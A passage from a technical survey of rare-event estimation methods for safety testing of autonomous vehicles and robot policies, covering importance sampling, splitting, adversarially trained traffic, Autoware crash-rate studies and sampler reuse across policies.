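On the synthetic problem, splitting performed almost exactly as ideal theory predicts. On MountainCar, its measured error was 45 times the ideal value. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to a failure region so thin and sharply curved that the chains could hardly move along it. The full method also did poorly there, with a mean-squared error of 0.09, or a typical error of about 31%, but it did much better than splitting.

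Splitting had a higher error than naive Monte Carlo on MountainCar, 0.54 against 0.24, but the naive runs were probably lucky. With 101,000 rollouts and a failure probability of 1.6 in 100,000, naive Monte Carlo should have an error of 0.62, and ten trials would give a figure as low as 0.24 only about one time in 25. A more cautious reading is that splitting gained little or nothing here, which is still a bad result for a method that should have been about 50 times better.

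In these tests, the shape of the failure region evidently matters more than the number of dimensions. Splitting worked well on the rockets, which have 100 dimensions to MountainCar's two. Practitioners may still be right that many dimensions cause trouble.

With only the gradual penalty and the gradients, the bridge method beat splitting on MountainCar and Rocket 1 but lost on the other two problems. Adding the flow gave the lowest error on all four. Naive Monte Carlo would have needed about 54 million rollouts to match that error on the synthetic problem, 490 times as many as the full method used. It would have needed 47 times as many on Rocket 1, 7.5 times as many on Rocket 2 and 6.5 times as many on MountainCar.

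Those factors probably make the method look a little better than it is. Sinha and colleagues chose its settings by trying several values on the synthetic problem, but for splitting they took the discard fraction from earlier work and set the number of steps to equalise the number of rollouts. More steps per copy might have helped splitting on MountainCar. They also count a rollout as one whether or not it returns a gradient, although computing the gradient takes extra work. Some simulators can't supply gradients, so the method has to get them from a surrogate model, as it did for the two car-racing policies.

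Each rocket design had to have a failure probability below 1 in 100,000 on a pad with a 15-metre radius. Naive Monte Carlo was enough to show that Rocket 2 missed this requirement by a wide margin. For Rocket 1, however, 91,000 naive rollouts would contain only about two failures, too few to tell whether the design met the requirement. Neural bridge sampling was precise enough to show that it didn't, so the engineers would have to enlarge the pad or design a third rocket.

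### Combining simulators of different accuracy

All these methods use a single simulator. Aylwin and Pinto's method, published in August 2026, spreads the work over several, from a crude and cheap one to an accurate and expensive one. It starts with the failure probability in the crudest simulator and adds a correction for each step up in accuracy:

p ≈ P(failure in simulator 0) + Σ [P(failure in simulator ℓ) − P(failure in simulator ℓ − 1)].

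A scenario can fail in one simulator and pass in a neighbouring one only if its score is close to the threshold. The method therefore uses splitting to move scenarios into narrower and narrower bands around the threshold, and runs the compute-intensive simulators only on scenarios in those bands.

Aylwin and Pinto's method can save a lot of computation when accurate simulators are slow to run. Suppose each better simulator has a quarter of the error of the one before and takes eight times as much computation. In theory, halving the error of the final estimate then multiplies the computation by about 11 for naive Monte Carlo, by 5.7 for a standard method that combines simulators without splitting, and by 4 for Aylwin and Pinto's method. In experiments, their method came close to its predicted rate. An existing adaptive method needs about as much computation but produces fewer scenarios near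 the threshold. At the highest level of accuracy, it found between 3 and 43 on average, compared with about 90 for Aylwin and Pinto's method.

The paper's tests do not yet show that the method works for rare failures. One test used a simple function with failure probabilities of 31% and 3%, and the relative errors were larger for the rarer event. The other used a differential equation with eight random quantities. The paper leaves rare events to future work.

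Driving would also strain the method's assumption that a crude simulator's score differs from the true score by at most a known amount, which shrinks as accuracy improves. This is reasonable when solving a differential equation on a finer grid. But a camera policy might detect a pedestrian in a detailed rendering and miss them in a crude one, changing the score from that of a safe stop to that of a crash. The crude score could then lie far outside the band around the threshold, where the method never checks scenarios with the better simulator.

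## Estimating crash rates in long drives through interactive traffic

Most of the samplers described so far fix the whole scenario before the run begins, which works for ten seconds of highway driving. On a drive across town, the surrounding drivers react to the policy under test and make new decisions many times a second. To make crashes more frequent, the tester has to alter the probabilities of those decisions during the run, and every alteration changes the run's importance weight.

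### How importance weights explode over time

As in the Mcity traffic model, the probability of a drive is a product over its time steps. If the tester leaves the starting state alone, the importance weight is also such a product:

w(x) = [P(u(0) | s(0))/q(u(0) | s(0))] × [P(u(1) | s(1))/q(u(1) | s(1))] × …

Here s(k) is the state of the traffic at step k, u(k) is the other vehicles' actions at that step, and P and q give the probabilities of those actions under the base and proposal distributions.

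Suppose time advances in tenths of a second, and at each step the driver in the next lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance of swerving. A swerve causes a crash only at the one step when the two cars are side by side, so the failure probability is 1 in 10,000. The tester makes swerves a hundred times as likely at every step, so each swerve multiplies the weight by 0.01 and each step without one multiplies it by 1.01. The mean square of the weight grows by 1% per step, compounded over the drive. The table gives the number of rollouts required for a 10% relative error.

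| Length of drive | Swerves likelier at every step | Swerves likelier at the critical step only | Naive Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 26,000 | 9,900 | 1 million |
| 1 minute | 3.7 million | 9,900 | 1 million |
| 10 minutes | 5 × 10²⁹ | 9,900 | 1 million |

For a one-minute drive, altering every step is already worse than naive Monte Carlo, because the proposal rarely produces the kind of crash that is typical under the base distribution. The fatal swerve is the only swerve in 94% of crashes under the base distribution, but in only about 1 in 410 under the proposal. The rest include extra swerves unrelated to the crash, each of which makes the weight a hundred times smaller.

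If the tester alters only the step that matters, the number of simulated drives needed doesn't depend on the length of the drive. But nobody knows in advance when that step will come, so the proposal distribution has to depend on what is happening on the road.

### Proposals that depend on the current state

Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give a formula for the ideal proposal of this kind. Let V(s) be the probability of failure from state s, and V(s, u) the same probability just after action u. The ideal proposal is

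q*(u | s) = P(u | s) × V(s, u)/V(s).

Under the ideal proposal, an action that triples the chance of failure becomes three times as likely. Each step then multiplies the run's weight by V(s)/V(s, u). If the current state and action fully determine the next state, V(s, u) equals V at that next state and cancels the numerator of the next step's ratio. The product of these ratios is therefore V at the start divided by V at the end. A failed run ends with V = 1, so its weight equals the failure probability from its starting state, regardless of the run's length. In a state where no action affects the chance of failure, V(s, u) equals V(s), and the ideal proposal keeps the traffic's original action probabilities.

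Anyone who knew V would already know the crash rate, so the tester has to learn an approximation of V. Corso and colleagues tried two forms of reinforcement learning, which improves a network through repeated trials. The first trains a network to predict V and derives the proposal from it. The second adjusts the proposal directly, using a version of the cross-entropy method where the action probabilities depend on the state.

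The test problem was a controller that balances an upright pendulum while random torques push it for 20 steps, or one second. The controller failed in about 2 of every 100,000 runs. Naive Monte Carlo with 50,000 runs produces about one failure on average, and its average error was about 100%. The direct method did best, with average errors of 11% when the torques came from a short list of values and 10% when they varied continuously.

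But with continuous torques, it needed two proposals to do this. The pendulum can fall left or right, and a single proposal tended to learn only one direction, which made the estimate 51% too low. With two proposals, each learned a different direction. The reference value came from 5 million naive rollouts with about 100 failures, so it is uncertain by about 10%, and the test can't show whether the real error was smaller. In early experiments, both methods failed when each action had many dimensions.

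Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) use a different method to learn the same kind of proposal in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. Their method keeps a set of runs and updates it repeatedly. The current proposal generates new runs, and each may replace an old run, with a probability that depends on the ratio of their weights. They then train a network to reproduce the actions in the updated set. The weights of safe runs shrink gradually with distance from failure, much as in neural bridge sampling, so the method can make progress before it finds a failure.

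They tested it on the same pendulum, a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, a system that advises pilots on how to avoid another aircraft, and an F-16's automatic system for avoiding the ground. The table gives average absolute errors over ten trials of 50,000 rollouts. The "2022" column shows results for the direct method of Corso and colleagues.

| Problem | Steps | Random numbers per run | Failures per 100,000 | Naive | Cross-entropy | 2022 | 2024 |
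|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 20 | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Crosswalk | 100 | 500 | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoidance | 40 | 40 | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 | 200 | 1,200 | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

One proposal was enough for both of the pendulum's failure modes, because it pushed the pendulum in the direction it was already leaning. For the F-16, the proposal increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft was due to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre.

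The comparison may be unfair to the 2022 method. Its 47% error on the pendulum is close to the error its own paper reported with one proposal, and far from the 10% reported with two. But the new method also did much better than the cross-entropy method on three of the four problems, and it handled 1,200 random numbers per run. Two hundred steps is still short for traffic, since a 15-minute drive at ten steps a second has 9,000, with several vehicles acting at each step.

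### Altering traffic only at critical moments

The ideal proposal leaves traffic unchanged whenever nothing the other drivers do can affect the outcome, which is most of the time. Feng, Yan and colleagues showed in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021) that sparse changes to natural traffic can greatly reduce the number of test miles without biasing the estimate. They chose those changes with hand-designed rules. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues from the same group trained a neural network to choose them instead.

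Every tenth of a second, each nearby vehicle can change lanes left or right or choose one of 31 accelerations. The sampler estimates how likely each vehicle is to cause a crash within about a second, accounting for how often real drivers make each manoeuvre. If no vehicle poses such a danger, they all drive naturally and the weight stays the same. Otherwise, the sampler picks the most dangerous vehicle, and the network outputs the probability that this vehicle makes its dangerous manoeuvre. The other vehicles drive naturally.

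Ordinary reinforcement learning can't train such a network, because crashes are so rare that almost every recorded step adds only noise to the training signal. Dense reinforcement learning keeps only the critical steps, those at which some action would change the chance of a crash, and joins them together. The other steps contribute nothing to the signal on average, so removing them reduces its variance without changing its expected value, as Feng and colleagues prove. They also show that if 1% of the steps remain, the variance falls to 1% or less of its former value, provided that the strength of the signal doesn't depend on whether a step is critical. They argue that this condition holds early in training, when the network's outputs are still random.

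The effect is visible in a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car under test and earned a reward whenever that car crashed. The dense version discarded 99.3% of the steps, including every step of 80.5% of the drives, and learned to cause crashes, whereas the ordinary version used all the data and learned nothing.

### Training the sampler without hiding crashes

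A sampler that causes as many crashes as possible can estimate the failure probability badly, as the braking example showed. Feng and colleagues therefore derived the reward for their main task from the variance of the estimate. That variance depends on the average of w² over crashes, with all other drives counting as zero, so this is what training should minimise. To calculate it from drives that some other sampling rule has generated, they use the reward

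r(x) = −1{crash} × w_new(x) × w_data(x),

where w_new is the drive's weight under the proposal in training and w_data is its weight under the rule that generated the data. Averaged over the data, the reward equals minus the quantity to be minimised, because the density of the data rule cancels out. A drive without a crash earns zero and a crash earns a penalty. The penalty is large for a crash that is fairly common in natural traffic but that the new proposal would seldom produce, and it shrinks as the proposal makes that crash more likely.

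Reinforcement learning often generates its training data with the network being trained, which would be a mistake here. Crashes that the network never produces are missing from the data, so they add nothing to the training penalty, even though missing them ruins the estimate. Training can then lower the measured penalty by avoiding crashes that are hard to sample. Feng and colleagues tried generating the data this way, and the resulting traffic gave crash rate estimates that were too low.

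They avoided the problem by generating all the training data with one fixed rule (a "behaviour policy" in reinforcement learning). At each critical moment, the most dangerous vehicle had a 1% chance of making its dangerous manoeuvre and otherwise drove naturally. The data therefore kept including crashes that the network had begun to neglect, with large penalties attached. The resulting estimate agreed with naive Monte Carlo. In theory, the best rule would concentrate on the important crashes that the current network produces too rarely, and would change as the network learned. But the fixed rule worked in all their experiments, and they found that the exact probability hardly mattered.

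This protection depends on the sampler's estimate of danger. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe for Mcity, the sampler estimates danger using a model of human driving in place of the policy under test. If the policy crashes where a human wouldn't, the sampler may classify the moment as safe and leave the traffic unaltered. The crash rate estimate is still unbiased, but such crashes occur no more often than they would in naive Monte Carlo, and a short test could easily miss them.

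### From 190 million tests to 91,000

In the main experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway in each test. In natural traffic it crashed about 1.6 times in 10 million tests. Feng and colleagues counted how many tests it took to get a 90% confidence interval extending 30% either side of the estimate. Naive Monte Carlo took 190 million tests, while the trained traffic took 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. The same trained traffic also cut the number of tests by a factor of about a thousand for a second vehicle model.

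Crashes were 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic as in natural traffic, but the gain in precision was about a tenth as large. This is because the trained traffic needed about 290 crashes to reach the target precision, while naive Monte Carlo needed about 30.

The 91,000 tests don't include training, which ran on 500 processor cores. The 234 million naive Monte Carlo tests used as a check contained only about 37 crashes, so a bias of 20% could easily have gone unnoticed. The comparisons of individual crash types use even fewer crashes.

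Longer drives are a stronger test of whether the weights remain stable. The table gives the results for a three-lane highway at the same precision.

| Length of each test | Naive tests | Tests in trained traffic | Total distance in trained traffic | Saving in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 100 million | 44,000 | 18,000 km | 2,300 times |
| 2 km | 25 million | 17,000 | 34,000 km | 1,500 times |
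| 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 18,000 km | 2,100 times |
| 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 45,000 km | 940 times |

Lengthening each drive from 400 metres to 25 km, a factor of about 60, raised the total distance by a factor of only 2.5. At highway speed, 25 km takes about 15 minutes, or 9,000 steps. Training skipped 99.76% of these steps as uncritical, which leaves about 20 at which the weight can change. Even so, the method saved less than half as much at 25 km as at 400 metres, so longer drives seem to make the weights noisier.

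Feng and colleagues also drove a real car running Autoware around two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic. Estimating the car's crash rate to the same precision took 156 tests on a highway track and 117 at Mcity, while naive testing would have taken more than 20 million on each track. They used a simplified traffic model to keep the experiment manageable, so the resulting crash rates are weak evidence about crash rates on real roads.

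### Autoware's crash rate at Mcity

Liu and colleagues published a fuller assessment of Autoware in October 2026, using a simulation of Mcity. The first part tested 14 manoeuvres, and Autoware had to avoid a collision in every run to pass each one. It passed six: responding to cut-ins, following another car, responding to a car drifting over from the next lane, stopping for pedestrians at a crosswalk, passing a vehicle that partly blocked the lane, and obeying traffic lights. Among the eight it failed, it collided in 79% of runs where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, but in only 2.6% of unprotected left turns.

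In an earlier version of the assessment, from May 2025, Liu and colleagues also reported six passes out of 14, but not the same six. Autoware had passed unprotected left turns and merging into a roundabout, and had failed on cut-ins and on cars drifting over from the next lane. The test cases for some manoeuvres had changed, so it isn't possible to tell from the results whether the software got better or worse. A count of passes is a weak measure of safety, since the total stayed the same even though four results changed.

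The second part estimated a crash rate from about 3,500 laps of a route through intersections and roundabouts, in traffic that the researchers had calibrated to crash records. Autoware crashed about 3.01 times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human benchmark, which was Michigan's rate of 3.00 crashes per million miles. The same estimate appears in the May 2025 version, so it doesn't describe Autoware as it was in late 2026.

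The test bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so the crash rate reflects its driving decisions and not perception errors. In roundabouts, for example, Autoware relied on its right of way and reacted to an aggressive merging car only once the car was in its path.

The ratio of 1,000 is probably too high, because official crash records usually miss minor bumps, whereas the simulation counted impacts below 5 mph. The Mcity route also has more intersections and roundabouts per mile than the average Michigan road. But neither difference could plausibly account for a factor close to 1,000.

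A policy that crashes this often hardly needs a special sampler, because naive Monte Carlo would record 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, enough for a relative error of about 10%. A policy as safe as the human benchmark would need 33 million miles to record as many crashes, so the acceleration matters for policies that safe. The printed formula for the sampler is also wrong. Liu and colleagues say that they mix natural and dangerous behaviour, but the formula multiplies probabilities that already add up to 1 by 3,000. They can't have used this formula, so another laboratory couldn't reproduce the sampler from the paper alone.

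### How "2,000 times" became "1,000 times"

In March 2025, *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) had used the same simulator to estimate Autoware's crash rate at 4.16 per thousand miles, "about 2,000 times higher" than the human rate. Two months later, the reported ratio was 1,000. It fell both because Autoware's estimated rate was lower and because the human benchmark had risen from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles. The table shows the ratio for each combination of Autoware estimate and human benchmark.

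| Autoware crashes per thousand miles | Human benchmark of 1.86 per million | Human benchmark of 3.00 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 4.16 (March 2025) | 2,237 | 1,387 |
| 3.01 (May 2025) | 1,618 | 1,003 |

Changing the benchmark divides the ratio by 1.61, and the lower Autoware rate divides it by 1.38, so the benchmark change accounts for about 60% of the fall on a log scale. Comparing only the two headline ratios would wrongly suggest that Autoware had become twice as safe in two months.

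Even the fall from 4.16 to 3.01 may not reflect better software. Both papers report 936 hours of testing on the same type of cloud computer, but Sun and colleagues count about 6,000 drives and the later paper about 3,500. The later estimate may therefore come from a new analysis of some of the same runs. A tester comparing two versions of a policy should use each version's crash rate in the same traffic, because ratios to a human benchmark also change when the benchmark is revised.

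### Generating failures without estimating their probability

Diffusion models can generate varied failures, as in the truck test by Warner and colleagues. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied one to a car crossing an intersection while another car approached. The car under test made 23 observations of the other car's position and speed, each with some sensor error. The model learned to turn random noise into sequences of sensor errors that lead to a collision. It trained in stages on its own output, each time keeping the sequences that brought the two cars closest together.

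The model's "failure rate" in the paper is the share of its generated sequences that end in a crash. It measures how efficiently the model finds crashes, not the probability that the car crashes under normal sensor error. Wang and colleagues estimated that probability by naive Monte Carlo, with about 770 million runs over three weeks on a computer cluster. In the table, coverage measures how much of the variety of real failures the model reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 1.

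| Where the other car came from | Crashes per million naive runs | Share of generated runs that crashed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 757 | 0.5% | 0.90 |
| East | 92 | 1.6% | 0.78 |
| West | 22 | 0.9% | 0.43 |
| South | 1.5 | 21% | 0.80 |

The model's failure rate is highest for the south, where real crashes are rarest, and lowest for the north, where they are most common, so a tester who used it to measure danger would confuse the safest case with the most dangerous.

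To estimate p from the generated failures, the tester would need importance weights, which depend on the probability density with which the model generates each sequence. A standard diffusion model doesn't provide this density directly, because many different series of random denoising steps can lead to the same result. The tester could instead fit a normalizing flow to the generated failures and use it as a proposal, as Norden and colleagues did with the failures from splitting. But coverage for the west was low, so a proposal based on those examples could miss a large part of the real failures.

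## Using one scenario sampler for several policies

Finding a good proposal distribution can take more rollouts than using it to estimate a failure rate. In the I-80 experiments of 2018, the search for the lidar policy's proposal took five times as many rollouts as the estimate. A developer with ten candidate policies would therefore rather search once and reuse the proposal. Reuse also tests every policy in the same scenarios, so none is given easier ones by chance. But a proposal fitted to one policy's failures may rarely produce scenarios in which another policy fails, which makes the second policy look safer than it is.

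### How the worse policy gets a perfect record

Suppose policy A fails everywhere in region 1 of the scenario space and policy B fails everywhere in region 2, and neither fails anywhere else. The base distribution, which is correct this time, gives region 1 a probability of 2 in 100,000 and region 2 a probability of 3 in 100,000. B therefore fails 1.5 times as often as A.

The tester fits a proposal to A. Half of the proposal's draws land in region 1 and one in a million lands in region 2. Within each region, the draws follow the base distribution. The tester draws 10,000 scenarios from the proposal and runs both policies in each. A fails in about 5,000 of them, and each failure has an importance weight of 0.00002/0.5 = 0.00004, so A's estimated failure rate is 2 in 100,000 with a relative error of 1%.

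The chance that none of the 10,000 scenarios lands in region 2 is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or 99%. Every weighted outcome for B is then zero, so its estimate and standard error are both zero. In nearly all the remaining tests, exactly one scenario lands in region 2. Its weight is 0.00003/0.000001 = 30, which makes B's estimate 300 in 100,000, a hundred times the true value. The estimator is still unbiased, but a tester who runs the comparison once has a 99% chance of choosing the worse policy.

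For B, the borrowed proposal is worse than naive Monte Carlo, which would find at least one of B's failures 26% of the time with 10,000 rollouts and would need a thirtieth as many rollouts for the same relative error. A valid upper bound would at least reveal the problem. By the rule of three, B could fail in up to 3 in 10,000 scenarios drawn from the proposal. If each of those failures had a weight of 30, B's failure probability could be as high as 0.9%, three hundred times its true value.

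This can happen even when the policies' failures overlap. Suppose B fails wherever A does, and in enough other scenarios to fail a hundred times as often overall. A proposal that samples almost only A's failures gives both policies the same estimate. A good proposal for B works for both, because A fails in about one draw in a hundred, so roughly 10,000 draws are enough to estimate A's failure probability to within 10%, however small it is. If one policy's failures include the other's, the shared sampler should therefore be designed for the policy that fails more.

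### Drawing from a mixture of proposals

Usually nobody knows whether the failures are nested like that. The general remedy is to fit a proposal qₖ to each of the K policies and draw from a mixture of them,

q_mix(x) = α₁q₁(x) + α₂q₂(x) + … + α_K q_K(x),

where the shares α add up to 1. Every policy runs in every scenario, and the estimate for policy k is

p̂ₖ = (1/N) Σ [p₀(xᵢ)/q_mix(xᵢ)] × 1{fₖ(xᵢ) ≤ γ}.

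In the example, suppose B's own proposal puts half its draws in region 2 and one in a million in region 1, the reverse of A's. An equal mixture of the two proposals then puts a quarter of its draws in each region. The table gives the results of 10,000 draws, in failures per 100,000 scenarios with standard errors.

| Scenarios drawn from | Estimate for A (true value 2) | Estimate for B (true value 3) |
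|---|---|---|
| A's proposal | 2.00 ± 0.02 | 0 in 99% of tests |
| B's proposal | 0 in 99% of tests | 3.00 ± 0.03 |
| Equal mixture | 2.00 ± 0.03 | 3.00 ± 0.05 |

The mixture is a little less precise for each policy than that policy's own proposal, but it ranks them correctly.

The denominator of each weight has to be the density of the whole mixture. If the tester divided instead by the density of the proposal that produced each scenario, the 5,000 draws from A's proposal would almost certainly add nothing to B's estimate, and the average over all 10,000 draws would be 1.5 in 100,000, half the true value. With the mixture density, no weight can exceed 1/αₖ times its value under policy k's own proposal. Policy k's estimate is therefore at least about as precise as it would be with a fraction αₖ of the draws, all taken from its own proposal.

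A sampler for one policy may need several mixture components. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes mixtures that cover every local mode of the dangerous set. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) points out that finding all of these modes can take a prohibitive amount of computation when scenarios have many dimensions. The base distribution can be another component, as in any defensive mixture.

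According to *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), a defensive mixture applied at each step limits the weight at that step but not the product of the weights over a run. If every step mixes a proposal half and half with the base distribution, each step can double the run's weight, so a long drive of 200 steps can multiply it by 2²⁰⁰. The tester can avoid this by picking one component at the start of a run and keeping it to the end. The mixture density is then a weighted sum of whole-run densities, and the run's total weight can't exceed 2. Computing that weight requires every component's density for the run, but no extra simulation.

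### Testing several vehicles in the same traffic

In two studies from the same line of research, traffic built for one vehicle worked for a different vehicle in one case and failed in another. The traffic that Feng and colleagues trained for one vehicle model in 2023 also sped up testing of a second model about a thousandfold, roughly half the speedup for the first. The estimated crash rate was still accurate, even though they hadn't refined the traffic for the second model. This is encouraging, but it is only one transfer between two vehicle models.

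*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports this failure in overtaking scenarios. The car under test passes two others, and the rear one may pull out into the tested car's path to overtake the front one. The sampler used a simple stand-in driver model to judge which moves were dangerous. When the stand-in drove more cautiously than the tested car, the estimate did not converge to the crash rate from naive Monte Carlo. The sampler probably left out some of the dangerous situations, because a cautious driver can avoid a crash that a bolder one can't.

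Yang and colleagues then mixed three samplers in equal shares, one each based on a normal, an aggressive and a cautious stand-in. The mixture gave the same crash rates as naive Monte Carlo for all three cars they tested. They also tuned the shares separately for each car. The table gives the average number of tests needed for a confidence interval extending 30% either side of the estimate.

| Car under test | Naive | Equal mixture | Tuned mixture |
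|---|---|---|---|
| Standard car-following formula | 123 million | 4.5 million | 2.8 million |
| Same formula, recalibrated | 70 million | 1.9 million | 1.5 million |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 157 million | 5.7 million | 3.7 million |

The first car was itself one of the stand-ins, so only the other two rows test transfer. The equal mixture is the better choice for comparing policies, even though tuning took at most 49,000 tests and saved at least 400,000. The tuned shares differ from car to car, so the cars are no longer tested on the same scenarios. Tuning also cut one stand-in's share to 2% for every car, which leaves little protection against missing failures that only that stand-in would reveal.

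The method assumes that at least one stand-in flags each state that is dangerous for the tested car. A tester can't confirm this without already knowing how the car fails. Overestimating danger is safer than underestimating it, because it wastes some rollouts but doesn't hide crashes. Feng and colleagues' traffic may have transferred well partly because they deliberately used a measure that tends to overestimate crash risk.

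### Learning from the failures of weaker agents

A developer often has many earlier versions of a policy saved from training. These versions fail much more often than the finished policy, and their rollouts already exist. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used such rollouts to train a network that predicts f(x), the probability that a policy fails when it starts from condition x. They also gave the network each version's place in training so that it could learn how failures change as a policy improves.

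The outcome in their simulators was partly random even for a fixed x. The variance of the estimate then depends on the integral of p₀(x)²f(x)/q(x), and the proposal that minimises it is proportional to p₀(x)√f(x). If x fully determines the outcome, f is always 0 or 1, so √f = f and the best proposal is again q*.

1. Draw x from the base distribution and keep it with probability √f(x). Otherwise draw again.
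2. Run the policy from x. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.
3. After N rollouts, divide the total by N and multiply by the average of √f over a large sample from the base distribution, which requires no simulation.

Multiplying f by a constant doesn't change the result, because the constant cancels. The network's estimates of how often the finished policy fails can therefore be off by a factor of a thousand, as long as they correctly show which starting conditions are relatively dangerous, and this makes failures of weaker versions of the policy useful.

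Uesato and colleagues tried this on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The table compares the number of rollouts needed to find one failure (the median of five policies) and to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

| Task | One failure, naive | One failure, predictor | Estimate, naive | Estimate, predictor |
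|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The saving is much smaller for estimating the failure rate (14 and 34 times) than for finding a failure (198 and 3,100 times), because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure. The estimates agreed with reference values from 5 million naive rollouts for the car and 20 million for the humanoid, so the predictor evidently did not miss a large group of failures.

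They also used the predictor to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different stages of training. After 500,000 rollouts, naive Monte Carlo had found no failures for 36 of the 50, which left a random choice among those 36. The predictor's choice was more than three times as reliable. Reliability rose and fell during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor strategy.

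This is close to the ideal case for transfer, because the predictor learned from the training process that produced the candidates. Two companies' driving systems have no such shared history. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is insufficient if a policy's failures look nothing like those of the weaker agents. As a safeguard, they suggest also running naive Monte Carlo and using the Monte Carlo estimate if at least several failures occur. This at most doubles the amount of testing. But when failures are rare, the naive run will probably produce none, so the tester will still have to rely on the predictor-based estimate without a check on it.

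### The criticality world model of 2026

More recent work has used such predictors to improve policies as well as test them. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (July 2026) trained a small network on rollouts of the policy they wanted to improve. Despite its name, this "world model" only scores the risk of failure. They used the scores to collect training data for a specialist policy, to decide when the specialist should take over from the original policy, and, in two of their five test domains, to choose evaluation scenarios. They drew these scenarios from a proposal distribution that mixes the risk scores with a uniform distribution.

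One of those domains was a simulated four-legged robot on bumpy ground. The weighted failure rate fell from 3.58 in 10,000 for the original policy to 1.47 in 10,000 for the combined system. In 119,920 matched rollouts, the combined system avoided 681 of the original's failures but failed in 335 rollouts where the original had not. A sampler aimed only at the original policy's failures would make an update look safer than it is, because it would undersample new failures like these.

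In the other domain, a real robot arm had to put a banana on a plate. The estimated failure rate was 11.2% for the original policy and 3.7% for the combined system. Both figures come from only 50 trials, and the weights were so uneven that the effective sample size (the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares) was 12.4. The trials were therefore about as informative as 12 equally weighted ones.

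The combined system hands a scene to the specialist only if the scene's risk score is high, and otherwise behaves exactly like the original policy. The two can therefore differ only in high-scoring scenes, which the sampler picks often. In this respect, comparing them is more reliable than a comparison with the specialist acting alone, because the specialist might fail in scenes that the network scored as safe, which the sampler picks less often.

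These results are only indirect evidence that the sampler transfers from one policy to the next. A direct check would be feasible for the four-legged robot, since about 280,000 naive rollouts would produce 100 failures of the original policy.

### When many policies can share the same samples

Multiple-policy evaluation is a related problem in reinforcement learning. The task is to estimate the average rewards of K policies so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within ε of the true value. Testing each policy separately multiplies the number of samples by K. If one data set can be used for all the policies, the number of samples needed grows only slowly with K, because the chance of a large error falls exponentially with the number of samples. *Explore Once, Evaluate Many* (Dragazis, Chen and Pacchiano, 2026) gives a bound whose main term grows with ln(2K/δ). At δ = 5%,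 this is 4.4 for two policies and 9.0 for two hundred, so a hundred times as many policies need only about twice as many samples.

The argument also extends to infinite families of policies. *Bounds on sample size for policy evaluation in Markov environments* replaces K with the number of representative policies needed for every policy in the family to be close to at least one of them.

This theory assumes that each policy chooses its actions at random with its own probabilities, and that the same action in the same state has the same consequences whichever policy chose it. One observed reward can then help evaluate every policy that might have taken that action. This works less well in crash tests, because a driving policy that computes an exact steering angle will almost never repeat another policy's actions. A rollout of policy A therefore provides little information about policy B, and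 both have to be run.

How similar the policies must be depends on where they overlap. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, derived the action distribution that minimises the sum of the K variances. In the one-step case, it is proportional to √(Σₖ πₖ(a)²r(a)²), where πₖ(a) is the probability that policy k takes action a, and r(a) is the reward. They then compare each policy's πₖ(a)²r(a)² with the average over all the policies. Let η_max and η_min be the largest and smallest of these ratios. With n shared samples, every policy's estimate is at least as precise as it would be with n samples of its own, provided that for each policy

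√(η_max/η_min) × (average of r)² ≤ average of r².

If r is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, both averages equal p, and the condition becomes √(η_max/η_min) ≤ 1/p. For a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, the policies' chances of taking a given fatal action can differ by a factor of up to 100,000. This limit is so loose because the benchmark is naive sampling, which is easy to improve on when failures are rare. The condition fails if one policy never takes a fatal action that another sometimes takes, because η_min is then zero.

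Dragazis and colleagues do not need overlap in individual actions because they assume that the expected reward is a linear function of d known features. Once the d coefficients are known, every policy's value can be calculated from its average features. Their algorithm first records which actions all K policies would choose in a shared set of situations, without carrying them out. It uses these choices to select a mixture of the policies, collects rewards under that mixture, and fits one regression for all K policies. Apart from the logarithm, the number of rewards needed depends on a measure of difficulty that is never more than d. Nobody has shown that this number is the lowest possible, and extending the method to decisions that affect later states is still an open problem.

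The guarantee is also far too loose for rare crashes. The number of samples it requires grows as 1/ε². Measuring a probability of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% requires an ε of one in a million, and therefore at least a trillion samples, whereas naive Monte Carlo requires 10 million.

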